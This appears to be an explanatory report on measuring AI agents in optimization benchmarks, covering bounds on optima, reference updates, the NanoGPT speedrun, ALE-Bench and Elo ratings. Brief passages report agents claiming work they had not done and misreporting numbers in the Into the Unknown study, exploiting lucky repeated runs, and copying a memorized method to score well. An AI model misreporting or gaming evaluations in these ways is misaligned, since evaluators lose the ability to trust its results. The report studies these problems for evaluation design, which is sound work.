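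*New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (Takhanov and Yun, 2026) recounts how AI agents recently raised the record for the kissing number in dimension 11. The coding agent AlphaEvolve raised it from 592 to 593, and agents sharing results on a platform called EinsteinArena then took it to 604. Those 12 extra spheres closed 4.3% of the gap between 592 and the upper bound of 868, but if the optimum is 604, they closed all of the gap that could be closed. The bound proves that the record is at least about 70% of the optimum, but we can't use it to tell whether the agents have finished or barely started.

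A tighter bound can also make an agent's result look better when the result hasn't changed. *New upper bounds for average kissing numbers* (2026) covers a related problem, in which the spheres may have different sizes and the goal is to maximize the average number of contacts per sphere. In 11 dimensions, the upper bound dropped from 1,736 to 916 while the best known value stayed at 438, so the same construction went from 25% of the bound to 48%.

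EinsteinArena's agents had a more useful guide than the distance to 868. According to *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026), the platform fixed the number of spheres and scored each arrangement by its total overlap. A valid arrangement has an overlap of 0, so a lower score means an agent is getting closer. But it is unknown whether any arrangement of 605 spheres can reach 0, which is the original open question.

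### Proved limits and believed limits

According to *Conic optimization for extremal geometry* (2025), many mathematicians thought for decades that the records for kissing numbers were the true values and that only the proofs were missing. In 17 to 21 dimensions, the records dated from 1967. Cohn and Li beat all five by changing the signs of some coordinates in the old arrangements, which made room for more spheres. In 17 dimensions, the record rose from 5,346 to 5,730.

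Researchers can also overestimate headroom by expecting a better optimum than exists. Many expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to fall to 2, its proved lower bound. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the best known exponent fell from about 2.371 in 2024 to below 2.258 in September 2026. That improvement closed about 30% of the gap to 2, but 93% of the gap to the true optimum of 9/4. Aaronson had thought that proving any lower bound above 2 would be hardly easier than proving P ≠ NP.

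The limit of N log N operations for the Fourier transform was easy to mistake for a proven limit because mathematicians had proved it under extra conditions. Morgenstern's 1973 proof, for example, applies only to calculations that never multiply by a constant larger than 1. In October 2026, new algorithms beat N log N by a small margin, though Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, described them as faster only in a "VERY theoretical sense". The older theorems remain true because the new algorithms don't meet their conditions.

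OpenAI's November proof removed the conditions and settled the minimum number of steps at about N times the square root of log N, in what Maier describes as the linear-circuit model. Each step in this model adds two available values with any weights, and moving data doesn't count as a step. For a million samples, log N is roughly 20 and its square root is roughly 4.5, so the number of steps could fall by at most a factor of four or five, before allowing for constants that might cancel the gain. Real programs spend much of their time moving data, so the theorem doesn't give a minimum running time. Someone who scores Fourier transform programs by running time would do better to calculate a bound from the hardware.

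### Estimates without a proof

When no useful bound exists, evaluators can try to estimate the optimum from the results of many runs. The method relies on extreme-value statistics, which describes how the best of many random draws behaves. If the runs are independent and their results have a fixed lower limit a, then under fairly general conditions the best of m runs approaches a at a regular rate:

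$$\text{average best of } m \text{ runs}\approx a+c\,m^{-1/k}$$

We estimate the constants c and k from the data. Suppose the best of 10 runs averages 12 seconds, the best of 100 averages 8, and the best of 1,000 averages 6. Each tenfold increase in runs should shrink the distance to a by the same factor, so (8 − a)/(12 − a) = (6 − a)/(8 − a), which gives a = 4. The distances are then 8, 4 and 2 seconds, halving each time.

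Small errors in the averages change this estimate a lot. If the last average were 5.7 seconds instead of 6, the estimate would be 2.6 seconds, and if it were 6.3, the estimate would be 5.0. Averaging more runs reduces that error, but a more serious one remains, because the formula estimates the limit of the process that produced the runs, not of the task. If all 1,000 runs came from agents tuning the same algorithm, 4 seconds is an estimate for that algorithm. It would be wrong as an estimate for the task, because C's program takes only 2 seconds.

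Runs of the same language model are less independent than they look, because the model tends to try the same ideas. Even different systems can agree without having reached the optimum. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) reports that agents in another system found new arrangements of 604 spheres in 11 dimensions. That makes 604 a more plausible optimum, but the kissing problem in 25 dimensions shows that failed searches can mislead. Takhanov and Yun started from an arrangement of 197,056 spheres and failed to find a gap for another one, but then deformed the arrangement differently and added two. By late September 2026, *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao et al., 2026) had reported an arrangement of 197,580. Extrapolating from the failed searches would have put the optimum more than 500 spheres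 too low.

Another approach is to plant a known optimum in an artificial problem. A designer can cut a square into irregular pieces and ask agents to pack them into the smallest possible square. No square with less area than the pieces can hold them, so the original square is optimal, and every agent's true headroom is known. This approach assumes that the artificial problem resembles the real one. The artificial problem may be easier, because real pieces rarely fit together perfectly, and agents may learn to recognize how the designer made the cuts.

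Planting a good solution doesn't guarantee that it is the best one. Suppose a designer generates a random network of 1,000 people in which each pair has a 50% chance of knowing each other, then makes 10 of them all know one another and asks for the largest such group. A network like this usually contains a group of about 15 by chance, so an agent could beat the supposed optimum without cheating. Planted problems are more useful for testing estimation methods. If extrapolating from repeated runs gives the wrong answer when the optimum is known, there is little reason to trust it when the optimum is unknown.

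Some benchmarks put an estimated optimum directly into the score. Bayesmark compares programs that tune the settings of machine-learning models. As Bayesmark's *How scoring works* explains, one of its scores is

$$\frac{\text{median result}-\text{estimated optimum}}{\text{random search's median}-\text{estimated optimum}}$$

On this scale, a program that reaches the estimated optimum scores 0 and random search with the same number of trials scores 1, so lower is better. Suppose random search reaches an error of 0.30, the estimated optimum is 0.10, and two programs reach 0.12 and 0.11. They score 0.10 and 0.05, so the better program seems to have half as much left to gain as the other. If the true optimum is 0.08, the scores should be 0.18 and 0.14, and the better program has three-quarters as much left to gain. A program that reached 0.09 would get a negative score, which would show that the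 estimated optimum was too high.

Bayesmark treats the estimated optimum as a fixed constant and leaves its uncertainty out of the error bars. This is reasonable for ranking programs on a given problem, since changing the constant doesn't alter their order. But it is risky when someone reads a score near 0 as proof that a problem is nearly solved, because a program that performs consistently can have narrow error bars even if the estimated optimum is far off.

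### Headroom after agents beat the experts

A bound remains useful after agents outperform every human, because it doesn't depend on how well people do. It can show whether a benchmark is worth continuing. If C's program takes 2 seconds and the bound is 1.9 seconds, later agents can gain at most 5%, and timing noise may hide the differences between them. If the bound is 0.01 seconds, the task might still separate agents for years, or C might already have the fastest program possible. Publishing the best known result alongside the bound lets readers see both possibilities, which a single percentage would hide.

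For many tasks, nobody knows a useful bound on the best result. The lowest possible loss of a language model depends on how predictable human writing is, which can't be calculated from the hardware. An error rate can't go below 0, but the lowest achievable rate may be well above 0 if some test labels are wrong or some cases are ambiguous. Tasks that people judge by taste have no measurable optimum.

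In InnoGym, Zhang and colleagues avoid estimating the best achievable result. They define an agent's performance gain as its result minus the best known result, so a positive gain means that the agent has set a record. The gain is reliable if the results are measured reliably, but it depends on how good the previous record was, and each new record changes the baseline for the next agent.

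## Updating the reference as records fall

B's 10 seconds and C's 2 seconds both beat the expert's 20, so the expert's program is no longer the best known solution. Benchmark designers can keep it as the reference, replace it after every new record, or replace it occasionally and measure how the old scores relate to the new ones.

### Three ways to handle a beaten reference

To freeze a reference, designers have to store the baseline and reference programs as well as their running times. Dong and colleagues date both programs and rerun them on whatever machine times the submissions. Nobody changes the programs after that date, so the scoring rule has to allow scores above 1 for submissions that beat the reference.

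*Scientist World* (2026), a benchmark in which models build methods to compete with those of ten research papers, fixes the unit of measurement as well as the reference. The unit is based on how widely results spread within a fixed group of models, and later models' scores on that scale have no upper or lower limit. The choice of group therefore affects scores for as long as the benchmark lasts. If the group's results on some measurement happened to be nearly equal, a modest improvement by a later model would count as many units.

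With a moving reference, the latest record becomes the target for the next entrant. The organizers keep the task and hardware the same. They put each claimed record through the gate, time it in fresh runs, and accept it only if it beats the old record by more than the noise. They then publish the program so others can check it and build on it.

Linked versions combine the two policies by keeping the reference fixed within each version. When designers replace the reference, they date the new version and run some of the same programs or agents under both the old and new versions, so that they can convert old scores to the new scale.

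Suppose an agent D later cuts the program's runtime to 1.8 seconds. The table shows the scores for B, C and D when they are scored in the order they submit, with the original program's 100 seconds as the baseline for all three.

| Agent | Seconds | Log-ratio score, expert as frozen reference | Log-ratio score, previous record as reference | Speedup over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 2 |
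| C | 2 | 2.43 | 1.70 | 5 |
| D | 1.8 | 2.50 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

D wrote the fastest program but has the lowest score in both of the columns that use the previous record. These scores therefore fail the most basic requirement, which is that a better result on the same task should never score lower. They also depend on the order of submission. If D had submitted before C, C's program would have been 11% slower than the record instead of five times as fast.

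Another problem with counting records is that it rewards an agent for splitting one improvement into several. C could have submitted programs that took 8, 6, 4 and then 2 seconds, and collected four records. Multiplying the gains removes this advantage, since 10/8 × 8/6 × 6/4 × 4/2 is still 5. Likewise, the expert's gain of 5, B's 2, C's 5 and D's 1.11 multiply to 55.6, which is D's speedup over the original program. Anyone with the full list of record times can therefore recover the scores on a frozen scale. The percentages by which each agent beat the record also work, but only if no record is missing.

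### Why equal gains are not equal achievements

D cut the running time by 10%. An agent that cut the original program's time from 100 seconds to 90 would get the same percentage, perhaps by deleting one wasteful loop. D's improvement was probably harder, because the program was already 50 times as fast as the original. But if C introduced a new algorithm and never tuned it, the next 10% may have been easy.

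*Frontier-Eng* measured how quickly gains shrink when an agent keeps revising its own solution. Across eight models, the frequency of improvements fell roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds, and the size of each improvement fell roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of improvements. If the chance of an improvement in round t were exactly 1/t, an agent would average about 2.9 improvements in the first 10 rounds and 2.3 in the next 90. If the size pattern also held exactly, its fifth improvement would be a fifth the size of its first.

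Random draws would produce the same falling frequency. In a sequence of 100 random numbers, the last has a 1 in 100 chance of being the highest so far, because each is equally likely to be the highest. The slowdown is therefore no evidence that an agent is close to the optimum, or even that it learns from earlier rounds. However, Frontier-Eng found that long chains of revisions mattered for the hardest improvements, and that spreading a fixed budget over many parallel attempts could not replace them.

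InnoGym adds a second measure, novelty, to the gain over the best known result. An AI judge compares the method in a valid solution with the known methods, and novelty is the distance to the nearest one. Zhang and colleagues call a result a breakthrough if both its gain and its novelty are high. A high gain from a familiar method is a performance innovation, and a new method that only matches the record is a conceptual innovation. If C invented an algorithm and D only tuned it, C would get credit for a breakthrough and D would get little credit on either measure.

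Novelty is also measured against a reference that changes. It is the distance to the nearest known method, so adding a solution to the known set can lower it but never raise it. Once C's method was public, a copy of C's program would have a novelty near 0. The measure also relies on the judge's opinion of how different two methods are. A very unusual method may be bad, and InnoGym treats a new method that does much worse than the record as failed exploration.

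In InnoGym's 2025 experiments, some agents found novel methods, but their solutions were too fragile to approach the best human results. The main experiments used DeepSeek-V3.1, which is much weaker than the models of late 2026.

Some of InnoGym's 18 tasks came from contests in which an entrant's score depended on the other entrants. Zhang and colleagues converted these to absolute scores and kept a conversion only if it agreed closely with the original ranking. Under the original scoring, a new entrant could have changed everyone's gain even if their solutions stayed the same.

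### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight NVIDIA H100 processors. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) lists the records from May 2024 onward, starting with a recipe that took 45 minutes. Thirty-six contributors had set 77 records by March 2026, reducing the time to 86 seconds. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes a record of 81.2 seconds in May, and in June Wang (2026) reported one of 77.34 seconds.

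| Date | Main change | Previous record (seconds) | New record (seconds) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Better settings and position encoding | 2,700 | 1,884 | 1.43 |
| October 2024 | Muon, a new optimizer | 1,884 | 1,494 | 1.26 |
| October 2024 | Newer version of PyTorch | 786 | 720 | 1.09 |
| November 2024 | FlexAttention, a new PyTorch tool | 432 | 302 | 1.43 |
| May 2026 | Small change to attention, fewer training steps | 81.8 | 81.2 | 1.01 |
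| June 2026 | AI-driven work by the company Recursive | 79.7 | 77.3 | 1.03 |

Muon, an optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training), was original research that developers later used to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The FlexAttention record produced a larger speedup than Muon did, although it came mainly from switching to a tool that PyTorch had just released. The May 2026 record saved six tenths of a second after dozens of failed experiments. In percentage terms, that was less than a tenth of what the PyTorch upgrade saved.

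The speedrun also shows that a record can stall while it is still far from the optimum. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025, after contributors had applied a long list of optimizations. It then dropped to 2 minutes and 20 seconds. Later runs have taken less than half of the 3-minute time, so anyone who had treated that record as close to the optimum would have been wrong by more than a factor of two.

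To qualify, a program must leave the training and validation text unchanged. In January 2025, when the record was 2.99 minutes, one contributor reached the target in 2.77 minutes by changing how the program splits text into tokens. The result didn't count because the rules don't allow changes to the tokens.

Training involves chance, so the same program ends with a slightly different loss each time. Entrants must supply enough runs to show, at a significance level of p < 0.01, that the average loss meets the target of 3.28. If the true average were above 3.28, results that good would appear less than 1% of the time. Entrants can shorten training until the loss only just meets the target, but they then need more runs to show that it does. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.002, a program that averages 3.278 needs about 6 runs to qualify, while one that averages 3.279 needs about 22.

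A contest can also require each new record to beat the last by a minimum margin. *record submissions*, the rules page of a related contest, Parameter Golf, sets this margin at 0.005 nats, the unit used for loss in the speedrun. Margins keep trivial records off the list but can exclude real progress. A 1% minimum in the speedrun would have excluded the May 2026 record.

A method that sets a record may not work elsewhere. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* warns that the speedrun suffers from benchmark hacking and misses effects that depend on model size. Jordan and colleagues tested an October 2024 version of the speedrun recipe on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times as many as the speedrun model. It matched the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 for $233, compared with $576 for the standard recipe, a 2.5-fold saving. On the smaller model, the recipe was by then at least 3.4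 times as fast as the original. Much of the gain carried over in that test, although later records may depend more on the details of the speedrun.

### Linking old scores to new ones

The speedrun's organizers changed their rules after record 21, then timed that record again to link the old rules to the new ones. They started timing ten training steps that they had previously excluded, and they banned a compiler setting that made the program faster but needed about 25 minutes of untimed preparation. Under the new rules, the same program took 2.997 minutes instead of 2.933. Record 20 had taken 2.992 minutes under the old rules, so comparing it with record 21's new time would make the newer program look slower. Record 21's 3.8-second increase is only a rough correction for other programs, because the banned setting may have helped some more than others.

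When only the reference changes, designers can convert scores without running anything again. Suppose they replace the expert's 20 seconds with C's 2 seconds and keep the 100-second baseline. The reference's gain changes from log 5 to log 50, so

$$\text{new score}=\text{old score}\times\frac{\log 5}{\log 50}$$

Updating the reference multiplies log-ratio scores on this task by about 0.41, so B's score drops from 1.43 to 0.59 and C's from 2.43 to 1. Each task has its own factor, so converting a published average requires the scores for the separate tasks. A score clipped at 3 can't be converted either, because clipping discards the actual result.

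The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that combined scores are directly comparable only if they use the same references. Beam's developers used a model they wanted to match or beat as the lower reference and a stronger model, their current target, as the upper one. They replaced the upper reference with stronger models as development went on. They kept the references fixed within each comparison, and their confidence intervals do not include uncertainty in the references.

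Changing a reference can reverse the ranking of two versions of a model. Suppose version P scores 0.9 and 0.5 on two benchmarks, while version Q scores 0.6 and 0.7. P leads on average, 0.70 to 0.65. If a stronger upper reference doubles the distance between the two references on the first benchmark, both versions' scores there are halved. P now averages 0.475 and Q 0.50, so Q leads, although neither version has changed.

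New tasks are harder to link because no formula connects performance on one set of tasks with another, so designers need some agents to attempt both sets. Suppose three agents score 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 on the old tasks and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on the new ones. Halving the old score and subtracting 0.1 fits all three, so an older agent that scored 1.0 would probably score about 0.4 on the new tasks.

Dong and colleagues tested this idea on ALE-Bench, treating the easier half of its programming contests as the old version and the harder half as its replacement. Re-running three reference agents linked the halves almost as accurately as re-running every old model, with a difference of 1 to 3 points. This would not have worked with a moving pass mark, because the scores would have had no shared scale.

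The test was favorable because both halves came from the same benchmark and probably required similar skills. A replacement that tests different skills could change the agents' ranking, and then no conversion formula would fit them all. The designers also need access to the old agents, which they lose if a company withdraws a model. Storing old programs doesn't help, because a program written for an old task can't solve a new one.

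### Published records in the training data

Published records carry the same contamination risk as Kaggle winners' write-ups. If C's program is public, a later agent could reproduce it from memory and score 2.43 against the expert without optimizing anything.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how this affected InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI. Each agent gets 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a way of training a language model further. The agent's score is its method's improvement over a strong older method, divided by the improvement that SDPO, a published method, makes over the same older method. This is the linear formula with SDPO as the reference.

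GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method also slowed training. Comparing results after similar amounts of time, and counting only the legitimate part of the method, reduced its score to 15%. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones, so Epoch's researchers had to separate real gains from noise before scoring the results.

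Before Epoch finished its write-up, companies released newer models that showed signs of having memorized the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, searched the starting code for the method's name and got the highest score with a partial copy of SDPO. This score is evidence that Astra can implement a known method, but not that it can invent one. Astra still didn't match the published result, so a model that knows a method may not be able to reproduce the result in full.

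A moving reference offers some protection against memorization, because no model can memorize a record that nobody has set yet. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) instead uses past NanoGPT records for 19 tasks. In each task, an agent receives the program behind one record and must reproduce the next improvement, with or without a hint. Since those improvements are public, they may be in the training data of later models. Starting from the newest record avoids this, although published papers may already contain the idea that leads to the next record. Evaluators who want to use older records can start each model from the last record set before its training data ends and block its internet access.

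Another approach is to choose problems with no published answer. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them connected to US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-up projects to 15 papers. The agent receives the original paper with its code and data, carries out the project and writes a new paper. One project is to reduce the number of random samples a chemistry method needs. Another, which has no single quantity to improve, is to find how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate.

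Without an earlier result to use as a reference, the scientists set conditions for success. A submission passes if its claims are honest, its paper and code are complete, and it meets the scientist's standard for the project. None of the 135 submissions from nine agents met all three conditions. The honesty check failed 114 of them, most often because the agent claimed work it had not done or reported numbers that did not match its records.

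GPT-6 Astra graded the submissions and also passed the honesty check more often than any other agent, in 11 of 15 cases. Lee and colleagues examined the judge's reliability, but a comparison between agents would be more convincing if the judge weren't one of them.

These conditions stay the same when agents improve, so, like a fixed pass mark, they don't distinguish between results that exceed them. Once somebody publishes a good follow-up, later models can also learn from it.

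Designers can keep the tasks secret, as *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) does with eight problems in AI research. Secrecy prevents the reference from leaking, but outsiders then can't check whether it is any good.

### Who should hold the record

Four of the 77 speedrun records up to March 2026 credit both an AI agent and a human contributor. One of those agents found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months. Recursive's record in June cut the previous time by 3%. These cases are too few to compare the quality of human and AI ideas, and the list of records doesn't show how many attempts failed or how closely people directed the agents.

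Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes one such effort on a separate track of the speedrun, where entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings and try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. Agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ran about 10,000 experiments. Opus took the record with 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990.

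During the project, people beat the agents' earlier results, and the agents then built on their methods. When Prime Intellect required the agents to use original ideas, neither agent could improve on the baseline. The company's staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. Listing Opus as the sole record holder would hide much of this human work, although newer models may need less of it.

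The reference program has to be one that others can run, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. If a company announces a 1-second program but keeps it private, evaluators can list the claim, but they can't check the program or time it again on new hardware, so it shouldn't replace C's program as the reference.

Readers who want to know how far AI has moved ahead of people need to know who wrote the program. For them, a benchmark can list the best human result and the best overall result separately, with the date, tools and budget for each. On TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 already exceeds a reference that takes the best human attempt on each task. Once people stop competing without AI, the human record stops improving. It then shows what people had achieved by that date, as the human world records on Atari games do, and may underestimate what they could achieve with more time.

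AI systems may also set records too often for it to be practical to update the reference each time. If agents beat the record every few days, two agents tested in the same month could face different targets. Updating the reference once a year gives all agents tested that year the same target, and publishing every record in its raw units lets readers follow progress between updates.

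## Ranking agents against one another

Evaluators can avoid choosing a reference by asking only which of two agents did better. They can decide between B and C with a timer, without knowing the expert's time or the optimum. Comparison also works for outputs that nobody can measure, such as legal briefs, as long as a judge can tell which of two is better.

### Turning wins into ratings

The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns wins and losses into a common scale. It gives each agent i a positive strength p<sub>i</sub> and assumes that

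$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}$$

An agent twice as strong as another should win two comparisons out of three. Only the ratios between strengths matter, because doubling every strength leaves the win probabilities unchanged.

Elo ratings, familiar from chess, express the same model on a log scale. An agent's rating R<sub>i</sub> is 400 log<sub>10</sub> p<sub>i</sub> plus any constant, so

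$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means the higher-rated agent has ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, converts a lead of nearly 150 points into a win rate of about 70% in *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026). Chess federations update ratings after each event because players improve, but an AI model stays the same during a test, so evaluators can fit ratings to all the comparisons at once.

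Suppose agents A, B and C each speed up the same 30 new programs, and we record only which agent produced the faster version of each. C beats B on 20 programs and B beats A on 20, so each agent is twice as strong as the next, with strengths of 4 for C, 2 for B and 1 for A. The model then predicts that C beats A on 24 of the 30 programs. If it did, the model fits the results exactly, and the ratings of neighboring agents are 120 points apart.

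Real results rarely agree so well. If C beat A on only 20 programs, their direct record makes C twice as strong as A, while their records against B make C four times as strong. The usual solution is to choose the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives one condition per agent:

$$w_i=\sum_{j\neq i} n_{ij}\,\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}$$

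Here w<sub>i</sub> is the agent's total number of wins and n<sub>ij</sub> is the number of comparisons between i and j. The predicted wins must therefore equal the actual wins, which are 40 for C, 30 for B and 20 for A. By symmetry, C is as far above B as B is above A. If r is the ratio between neighbors, C's condition is

$$30\,\frac{r}{1+r}+30\,\frac{r^2}{1+r^2}=40$$

Trying r = 1.5 gives 38.8 and r = 1.6 gives 40.03, so r is just under 1.6 and the ratings are about 81 points apart. The fitted model predicts that C beats A on between 21 and 22 programs and beats B on between 18 and 19. These predictions are a compromise, because no set of strengths can match all the results exactly.

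### An agent that always wins

On the original program, C takes 2 seconds and B takes 10, so C wins every trial. If C were 10 times as strong as B, the chance of 20 wins in a row would be 15%. At 100 times it would be 82%, and at 1,000 times 98%. The probability keeps rising with the ratio, so the rating gap that best fits the results is infinite. The same happens whenever one group of agents has never lost to an agent outside it.

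Evaluators can get a finite rating by adding an assumption, such as crediting each side with one imaginary win. Twenty real wins then give odds of 21 to 1 and a gap of 529 points, while 200 real wins give a gap of 921. With half an imaginary win each, the gap after 20 trials is 645. The gap therefore changes with the number of trials and the assumption, even when the programs stay the same.

None of them reflects the fivefold difference in speed. C would have the same record if B's program took 3 seconds. When programs are nearly equal in speed, the rating depends on timing error. D takes 1.8 seconds, and if each timing has a standard error of 0.2 seconds, D beats C in 76% of trials and leads by 200 points. Averaging 25 timings per trial reduces the error to 0.04 seconds and raises the lead to nearly 1,500. On a single task with a measurable result, an Elo gap mostly reflects noise. Elo is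 more useful across many tasks, where it describes how consistently one agent beats another.

### ALE-Bench

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents among human programmers, using 40 past problems from the AtCoder Heuristic Contests, which the Japanese company AtCoder runs. A typical contest attracts about 1,000 entrants. Short contests last around four hours, and long ones last one or two weeks. In one problem, a program receives 1,000 food orders, chooses 50 of them and plans as short a route as it can that picks up each meal before delivering it. The program has two seconds per set of orders, far too little to find the optimum.

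In ALE-Bench, an agent can test its program on sample cases any number of times within the time limit, but it submits only once for the final evaluation. The benchmark adds up the program's scores on the hidden cases and finds the rank this total would have earned in the original contest. It then converts the rank into a performance figure, usually between 0 and 3,500, that can be compared across problems.

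The conversion uses Elo's logic in reverse. From the ratings of the people in a contest, we can predict how many of them would beat a player of any given rating. An entrant's performance is the rating at which this prediction matches their actual rank. If 99 people enter, all rated 1,500, the Elo formula above gives the person in tenth place a performance of about 1,890. Nobody beats the winner, which would make the winner's performance infinite, so the calculation counts half a person as beating them and gives about 2,420. In a field of 999 people rated 1,500, the winner would get about 2,820. AtCoder's formula differs in detail but also uses the entrant's rank and the strength of the field.

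Some contests use relative scores instead of adding up raw ones. For example, they may divide an entrant's score on each case by the best score anyone got on it. ALE-Bench recalculates the relative scores with the agent included, so an agent that sets a new best on a case lowers every human's relative score on that case.

AtCoder also combines a person's performances into an overall rating, which overstates how well agents perform. To encourage people to enter contests and take risks, AtCoder designed the rating to reward high performances without penalizing low ones. In Imajuku and colleagues' 2025 experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, refining each solution for four hours, earned a rating of 2,104, in the top 11.8% of human contestants, but its average performance of 1,520 was only in the top 22.3%.

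| Share of problems with a performance of at least | o4-mini-high | People with similar ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| 1,600 | 32.5% | 56.2% |

The model achieved excellent results slightly more often than people with the same rating, but good results far less often. Imajuku and colleagues therefore recommend judging AI systems by average performance, which is also the default figure in Epoch AI's *ALE-Bench* chart.

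Agents have improved quickly since then. Sakana AI, the company behind ALE-Bench, enters its own agent in live contests with AtCoder's permission. Its paper *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the agent came 21st among more than 1,000 people in May 2025. In a later contest, AHC058, the agent came first, ahead of 804 people. Sakana AI describes this as the first known win by an AI agent in a major real-time optimization contest.

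### Performance above the best human

ALE-Bench converts each score to a rank and a performance by comparing it with human results, so two systems that beat every human get the same rank and performance, however far apart their scores are. Wizwand's *Heuristic Competitive Programming on AtCoder Heuristic Contest 039* lists the raw scores for one such case.

| Entrant in AHC039 | Raw score |
|---|---|
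| SimpleTES (AI) | 567,503 |
| TTT-Discover (AI) | 567,057 |
| Best human | 566,997 |
| Second-best human | 557,212 |

TTT-Discover leads the best human by 0.01%, while the best human leads the next by 1.8%. SimpleTES leads the best human by more than eight times TTT-Discover's margin, but both AI systems would rank first. According to Wizwand's *Scheduling on AtCoder Heuristic Contest ahc058 (official leaderboard)*, Sakana AI's agent beat the best human in AHC058 by 0.08%, and the top five humans were within 0.3% of one another. The agent ranked first, but someone who knew only its rank could not tell whether it had won narrowly or doubled the best human's score.

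Imajuku and colleagues note that contestants often beat a contest's best score when they keep working on the problem after the contest ends, so the human winner's score is not the limit of what people can achieve.

Ratings can extend above the best human's if agents also compete with one another. Suppose agent X beats the top human in 90% of contests, and agent Y beats X in 90%. Each step adds about 380 points, so Y's rating is about 760 points above the human's, which implies that the human would beat Y about once in 82 contests. That figure is an extrapolation, because Y and the human haven't competed. Y might have a weakness that people can exploit and X can't, or it might never lose to a human. Y's rating measures its results against other agents, and the human's rating only provides a reference point for the scale.

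Imajuku and colleagues suggest ranking superhuman agents by their raw scores on each problem, which isn't an option in contests with exact answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the Algorithm Division of AtCoder's 2026 finals. A better system could solve those problems faster but couldn't solve more of them, whereas it could still find a shorter route on the food-delivery problem.

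### Percentiles and performance profiles

A percentile is the share of a pool that an entrant beats. It is easier to understand than a performance of 1,520, but it depends on who is in the pool. With a time of 25 seconds, agent A beats three of the five experts in the earlier example, or 60%. If five beginners with slower programs join the pool, A beats 80% of it. An agent that beats everybody also stays at 100% however much it improves.

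Performance profiles, which Elizabeth Dolan and Jorge Moré introduced in 2002 to compare optimization software, keep the size of each margin. For every task, they divide each agent's running time by the fastest time that any of the agents achieved. If T<sub>t,s</sub> is the time of agent s on task t, this ratio is

$$r_{t,s}=\frac{T_{t,s}}{\min_{s'}T_{t,s'}}$$

The profile ρ<sub>s</sub>(τ) is the share of tasks on which the agent's ratio is at most τ. At τ = 1, this is the share on which the agent was fastest, and at τ = 2, the share on which it took at most twice the fastest time. The full curve can distinguish an agent that often wins but sometimes fails badly from one that is never far behind. In the running example, the ratios are 1 for C, 5 for B and 12.5 for A, which preserves C's fivefold lead over B.

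The weakness is that the fastest time depends on which agents take part. Suppose E and F are compared on two programs, and G joins later.

| | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Second program | 15 seconds | 10 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Within twice the fastest time, without G | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | |
| Within twice the fastest time, with G | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

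Adding agent G to a profile can make F look better than E, even though E looked better before and neither has changed. Nick Gould and Jennifer Scott warned about this in 2016. They advised using profiles to see which solver does best overall, and being careful about using them to rank the rest.

Elo ratings can reverse in the same way. When every pair meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks agents by total wins. Suppose C beats B on 16 of 30 programs, and then a new agent beats C on 20 of 30 but loses to B on 20 of 30. C now has 26 wins and B has 34, so B overtakes C despite losing to C directly. ALE-Bench mostly avoids the problem because it compares each agent with the same group of people. Designers who use performance profiles can get similar protection by dividing every time by a stored reference time, but then they must again choose a reference.

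### The share of solutions at least as good

An older proposal compares an agent with every possible solution instead of with other competitors. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, suggested measuring "optimization power" by how small a target an optimizer hits. Count the possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take the logarithm:

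$$\text{score}=-\log_2\frac{\text{number of solutions at least as good}}{\text{number of all solutions}}$$

The score is measured in bits, and each additional bit halves the share of solutions that are at least as good. Going from the top 10% of solutions to the top 1% therefore adds as much to the score as going from the top 1% to the top 0.1%. *A universal score for optimizers* later proposed essentially the same formula for comparing game-playing programs.

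The van from the earlier example can carry only six different loads, counting the empty one, so we can work out the scores. The best load is worth $92 and the next best $77. The $77 load is among the best two of six, so it scores 1.58 bits, and the $92 load scores 2.58. To score the $77 load, we need the share of loads worth at least $77. We could estimate that share by drawing loads at random, without learning the value of the best one.

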